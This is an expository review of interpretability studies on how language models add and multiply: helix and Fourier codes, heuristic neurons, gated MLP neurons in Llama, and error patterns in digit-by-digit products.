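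The probes in that second study had to work for all four operations at once, which makes them more informative than a probe for products alone. A probe for products can pick the right token from a sum of two logarithms. A shared probe also has to give different answers for different operators. For example, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 × 3 = 6, but 1 + 5 = 6 and 1 × 5 = 5. Changing + to × therefore has to raise the probe's score for 6 relative to 5 for the first pair and lower it for the second. If the vector only added a code for the operator to a code for the numbers, the change would shift that relative score by the same amount for both pairs. The shared probe reached 92% by layer 29, so the model has very likely combined the operator with the operands by then, but this doesn't show that it has multiplied the operands with each other.

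### Addition by rotation

The most detailed account of addition uses circles like those in modular arithmetic. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They described each number's vector with nine functions: the number itself, and a sine and a cosine at each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this combination of a line and circles a generalised helix.

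Researchers tested the description in GPT-J by patching. They gave the model a problem with the wrong first number, inserted the fitted vector for the right one, and measured how much the right answer's logit rose. The fitted vector had 86% of the effect of the real vector. Keeping only the nine directions in which the vectors vary most gave 73%, so the fit seems to capture what the model uses and not just the largest variation.

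On this account, GPT-J adds in three stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the codes for a and b to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 turn them into a code of the same form for a + b. MLPs 19 to 27 then use this code to raise the logit of the answer. These layers closely match those identified by Stolfo and colleagues.

Kantamneni and Tegmark left 4,587 of GPT-J's neurons intact, about 1%, and set all the others to their average values. The model still completed 80% of the prompts. They then replaced the input of each intact neuron with a fitted sum of waves in a, b and a + b, which preserved about 75% of the performance.

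How MLPs 14 to 18 form the sum remains unexplained. A wave in a + b is made of products of waves in a and waves in b, as in the Clock method, so the interaction between a and b has to arise in these MLPs. The fitted waves describe only the input to a neuron's activation function. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities, but write that they "do not know the exact mechanism".

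### Inside one MLP of Llama

*Arithmetic in the Wild* traces addition in Llama 3.1 8B, including questions about months, weekdays and hours, to the MLP in layer 18. Just before this MLP, the paper finds separate small subspaces for the two inputs of a calendar or clock question, and swapping either input works more than 95% of the time. Just after it, swapping the inputs works much less well, but swapping the answer works almost every time.

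They then picked out the 28 neurons in this MLP that write most strongly to the subspace for the answer. These are 0.2% of the layer's neurons:

| Change to the layer-18 MLP | Accuracy on addition |
| --- | --- |
| None | 95% |
| All neurons except the 28 set to zero | 86% |
| The 28 neurons set to zero | 24% |
| The sign of the 28 neurons reversed | 3% |

The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum modulo its period. For 6 + 8, the groups with periods 2, 5 and 10 should produce 0, 4 and 4, the remainders when 14 is divided by each period.

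Llama's neurons are gated, so each multiplies two readings of the residual stream. In questions about the time of day, 17 of the 28 neurons use one reading mainly for the starting hour, a, and the other mainly for the number of hours to add, b. For example, one neuron's gate responds when a is a multiple of 5, and its other reading responds when b leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. The product of the two readings is a function of a times a function of b, which is the kind of interaction that a wave in a + b requires. When the researchers added up the output vectors of all neurons with the same period, weighted by their activations, the total pointed to the correct remainder.

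This explains part of the MLP step by identifying the neurons, what they read and where they multiply. But the division of labour is clear only for the calendar and clock questions. In plain addition, all 28 neurons mix both numbers in both readings, possibly because the model has begun to combine the numbers before layer 18. The study also shows by measurement that the outputs add up to the correct angle, but it doesn't derive this from the weights the way Yip and colleagues did with their integral for modular addition.

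The causal evidence is also limited. The researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size to make the model give a chosen answer, and even then the method failed on some prompts. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of the work by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind it, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

Circles also seem to matter less in some newer models. Juan and colleagues took the subspace that controls answers to additions and subtractions and kept only the half of its directions that best match Fourier features. Swapping these directions had 84% of the full effect in Llama 3.1 8B but 23% in Gemma4-12B.

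### Why the rotation account stops short of multiplication

The model adds b to a on a circle by turning the point for a by an angle that depends only on b. In multiplication, the size of each turn depends on the other number. With a period of 10, for example, the point for 7 × b lies at b turns of 252°, while the point for 3 × b lies at b turns of 108°. Circles in ordinary number order therefore give no shortcut to a product. A model could multiply by adding angles if it arranged the numbers by discrete logarithm, but the studies of language models discussed here don't report such an arrangement.

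Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence on multiplication comes from a task with a fixed factor, a × 1.5 for even numbers a. The table shows how much each replacement for the vector of a raised the right answer's logit in GPT-J, at the best layer:

| Replacement | a + b | a × 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The real vector | 8.34 | 7.86 |
| Principal components | 6.13 | 6.65 |
| Line and circles | 7.21 | 5.16 |
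| Circles only | 6.83 | 4.85 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 | 4.84 |

For a × 1.5, the line and circles do worse than the principal components and barely better than a polynomial. One possible reason is that the fit has no circle with a period of 20. The last digit of the answer repeats each time a increases by 20, but not each time it increases by 10. For example, multiplying 2, 12 and 22 by 1.5 gives 3, 18 and 33. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model's code for numbers may have structure that their fit doesn't capture.

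Even a better fit would have shown little about how the model multiplies two digits, because one factor was fixed. The answer then depends on a alone, so the model doesn't need to combine two varying numbers. The result shows that the code for a matters when the model multiplies by a constant, but it doesn't test how a model gets from 7 and 8 to 56.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues studied all four arithmetic operations, including products of two varying numbers, in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They concluded that the models use what they call a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm or a memorised list of problems. Many neurons each follow a simple rule and slightly raise the logits of suitable answers.

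They found the rules by plotting each neuron's activity for all pairs of operands. The main types are:

| Type | The neuron responds when |
| --- | --- |
| Range | an operand or the result lies in an interval, such as 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | an operand or the result leaves a certain remainder |
| Pattern | the digits fit a template, such as 1 in the hundreds and 2 in the units |
| Identical operands | both operands are equal |
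| Multi-result | the result is one of two to four unrelated numbers (division only) |

When a model computes 226 − 68 = 158, a neuron that activates for results between 150 and 180 raises the logits of all numbers in that range. Other neurons raise the logits of numbers that share other properties with 158, and the model outputs 158 because together the neurons raise its logit the most. Neurons that respond to only one operand often don't raise the logits of particular answers, and seem to prepare information for later layers.

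To classify a neuron, the researchers compared the problems that activate it most with the problems that satisfy a rule. If at least 60% matched, they labelled the neuron with that rule, and a neuron could have several labels. In Llama3-8B, 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to explain most of the model's behaviour, and 91% of these neurons had at least one label.

Two experiments tested whether the labels predict what the neurons do. In the first, the researchers switched off all neurons of one type. Accuracy on problems that satisfy that type's rule fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it usually fell less on other problems. In the second, they switched off, for each problem, only neurons whose rules apply to its operands and answer. This hurt performance far more than switching off the same number of neurons with other labels.

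The same study compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B solved with 50 that it got wrong. The failed problems had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of matching neurons didn't cause the failures. On the failed problems, these neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support, but the comparison doesn't explain why.

### What the labels mean for multiplication

On average, two operations share 54% of the neurons that are important to at least one of them. Multiplication therefore has many neurons of its own, and its labels need a separate interpretation.

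Labeling a neuron by the products it responds to can hide how the model computes them. A neuron that responds to products between 150 and 180 could take log a + log b as its input, which an additive code can provide. A neuron that responds only to products ending in 6 is harder to explain. If an ungated neuron reads an additive code and responds to 4 × 4 = 16 and 6 × 6 = 36, it must also respond to 4 × 6 or 6 × 4, even though 24 ends in 4. A neuron that avoids this mistake either receives an interaction between the two numbers from earlier layers or creates one in its gate.

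The heatmaps of Nikankin and colleagues show each neuron's final activity, after the gate. If the gate does the multiplying, "result ends in 6" would correctly describe what the neuron does but leave the multiplication unexplained. Plotting the two readings of each gated neuron separately, as *Arithmetic in the Wild* does for addition, would show whether the gate does the multiplying.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* provides the most direct causal results on multiplication. It identified important neurons in Llama-3-8B separately for symbols, code and word problems, and kept those that all three formats share. The model's accuracy on multiplication was 75% with symbols, 97% in code and 65% in word problems. When the model solved a problem in one format but not in another, the researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed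 one. Copying from code or word problems to symbols repaired 80% to 85% of the failures in multiplication. For addition and subtraction, copying repaired more than 97%. Copying the activity of the same number of random neurons repaired almost none.

The shared neurons influence the answer, but the experiment can't show that they compute it. The successful run uses the same operands, so its neurons may already hold the finished product. Copying their activity would then supply the answer without repairing the calculation. To test this, the researchers could copy activity from a problem with different operands but the same product, such as from 15 × 16 into a failed run on 12 × 20. If this repaired just as many failures, the neurons would mostly be carrying the product rather than computing it.

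The labels were also less stable than the repairs. Only 20.1% of the shared multiplication neurons got exactly the same types of label in all three formats, though this is far more than the 2.4% expected by chance. The labels in two formats had an average overlap of 0.76, but randomly shuffled labels had an overlap of 0.57 because most neurons have several common labels. Every shared multiplication neuron got a label, compared with 594 of 784 for addition, so knowing that a multiplication neuron has one is not very informative.

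### Lookup features in Claude

Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found something closer to a lookup table, though for addition rather than multiplication. They trained a stand-in for the MLPs of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, made of more interpretable units called features. When the model adds 36 and 59, one group of features approximates the sum. Another group works on the last digits. It includes a feature that is active when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9, and this feature favours answers ending in 5.

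A table of last digits has 100 entries, whether it is for addition or multiplication. A model that can store the addition table can presumably store the multiplication table too, where the entry for 7 and 8 would be 6, the last digit of 56. The finding makes a lookup plausible for digit products, but it isn't evidence that Claude uses one.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that track the last digit of a sum and others that track its tens digit, as some of Claude's features do. The examples are in layers 21 and 28, well after the addition neurons in layer 18, so they may respond to a sum that earlier layers have already formed. The paper notes that Nikankin and colleagues had already found the same kinds of neurons.

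### Do the two accounts describe the same neurons?

The rotation account and the heuristics account could apply to the same neurons. A neuron whose activity rises and falls with a period of 5 is most active when the answer has a particular remainder after division by 5, so the method of Nikankin and colleagues could label it "result modulo 5". They treat remainders after division by 10 as digit patterns, so a neuron with period 10 could be labelled "result ends in 4". A neuron with period 100 stays active over a long run of neighbouring answers, so it could be labelled a range detector. Pattern, modulo and range labels for the result are the three most common types among the addition neurons that Llama-3-8B shares across formats.

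The two accounts differ mainly in how the neurons work together. If the model adds by rotation, neurons with the same period form a coordinated group, and their output vectors must lie at the right angles for their sum to point to the answer. A bag of heuristics needs no such arrangement, because each neuron only has to make some suitable answers more likely.

Switching neurons off can't distinguish the rotation account from independent rules, because under either one, removing the neurons that respond most to sums with remainder 1 should hurt those sums most. The angles of the output vectors are more informative. In layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, they fit together as the rotation account requires, so coordinated groups seem to describe addition in this model better than independent rules. Fourier features have only a weak effect in Gemma4-12B, which is a reason not to extend this conclusion to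 language models in general. For multiplication, there is no comparable evidence that the neurons form such groups.

Replacing neurons would be a fairer test than removing them. Researchers could set each neuron to one value when its rule applies and another when it doesn't, then count how many answers are still correct. Kantamneni and Tegmark did something similar with waves, and the model lost about a quarter of its performance. Running the same test with rules would allow a direct comparison of the two accounts and show how much of the performance neither explains.

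Both sides also used only correctly answered prompts, Kantamneni and Tegmark for patching and Nikankin and colleagues for finding important components. This reduces noise, but it can hide a second method that works less reliably. The risk is greater for multiplication because models fail at it more often. Llama-3-8B solved 1,899 of 2,520 multiplication problems written in symbols, and Llama-3.2-1B solved only 528. The solved problems may well be the easy or familiar ones, whose answers a model is most likely to have memorised.

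The neuron-level studies also cover GPT-J, from 2021, and the Llama 3 models, from 2024, which are far less capable than the models of 2026. A model that gets over 90% of four-digit products right without writing out steps may multiply differently.

### One token or several

When the answer is a single token, the last layer has to give the right number the highest logit. The model can do this by combining partial clues. For 56, a rough size narrows the answer to the fifties and a last digit of 6 identifies it, so the model doesn't need to write the 5 and the 6 separately. A linear readout of the sum of the two digits' codes could choose the right product token without an MLP, although it could not choose the right last digit.

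A single-token test also limits which problems can be used. If the product is at most 999, at least one factor must be 31 or less, since 32 × 32 is 1,024. The set is small enough that the model could rely heavily on memorised products. The model also never has to write column digits and carry between them.

A model that writes one digit at a time predicts the 5 in 56 first, then runs all its layers again to predict the 6, and can use the 5 when it does. In longer products, the answer's approximate size and last digit are not enough to determine the middle digits.

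*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found groups of neurons for individual digit positions even in models that write the whole answer as one token. Replacing the activity of the units group during 347 + 231 with its activity during 261 + 512 = 773 changed only the last digit of the answer, giving 573 instead of 578. This addition has no carries, so the example doesn't show how the groups would exchange information in a multiplication.

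A model that writes one digit at a time can have the whole number ready before it writes the first. Juan and colleagues divided the 22 dimensions that control answers in Gemma4-12B into 9 that determine the next digit and 13 that the output layer doesn't use. They swapped those 13 between problems whose answers begin with the same digit, such as 52 and 57. The model still wrote the first digit correctly, but in 77.6% of cases its second digit came from the other problem's answer. The experiment covered addition and subtraction of small numbers. It is unknown whether a model can hold all eight digits of a long product in the same way.

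### Multiplication digit by digit

The evidence on longer products comes mainly from errors. In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, fine-tuned models that wrote every digit as a separate token did well on the outer digits of the product and badly on the middle ones. The paper attributes this to shortcuts, and measures how often each output digit stays correct when all but a few input digits are set to zero. The last digit of 27 × 38 depends only on the 7 and the 8. The first digit of a product often follows from the leading digits of the inputs. A middle digit has no reliable shortcut of this kind, because any small selection of input digits leaves out some that contribute to it.

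The paper concludes that language models learn a growing collection of symbol patterns instead of an algorithm. Accuracy does match the shortcuts, but a model on its way to learning long multiplication would show the same match, because the middle digits are harder whether a model is learning patterns or an algorithm. Bai and colleagues' network for column totals also learned the outer digits first and then learned the middle ones, so the order of learning doesn't show which method a model ends up with.

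Qwen3.5-2B reads and writes numbers digit by digit. Bolton and colleagues found that when it gets the tens digit of a product wrong, the wrong digit has the same parity as the correct one in 92.7% of cases, compared with 44.4% expected by chance. Its wrong answers are also close to the correct product, with an average error of 1.1%.

These two facts suggest that the model might compute the product's remainder after division by 20, which is determined by the product's last digit and the parity of its tens digit. This remainder depends only on the remainders of the two factors. For 38 × 47, these are 18 and 7. Their product, 126, leaves a remainder of 6, so the answer must end in 06, 26, 46, 66 or 86. A model that also estimated the answer at about 1,790 could narrow it to numbers such as 1,766, 1,786 and 1,806. If it then output the wrong one, the tens digit would usually still have the right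 parity.

Both accounts of addition describe this kind of periodic information, and here it appears in multiplication. However, the effect was much weaker in two other small Qwen models, at about 68% to 70%, and absent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B. Bolton and colleagues suggest that Llama and Gemma, which solved fewer than 30% of the problems, may be too inaccurate to show it.

Errors alone can't show how Qwen3.5-2B obtains the remainder, or whether it represents one. But the model's existing answers could be used to test the explanation. If it is right, most wrong tens digits should differ from the correct one by exactly 2, counting 0 as the digit after 9, because the nearest numbers with the same remainder are 20 away. If the model represented only whether the tens digit was odd or even, and nothing precise about the size of the product, differences of 4 should be just as common.
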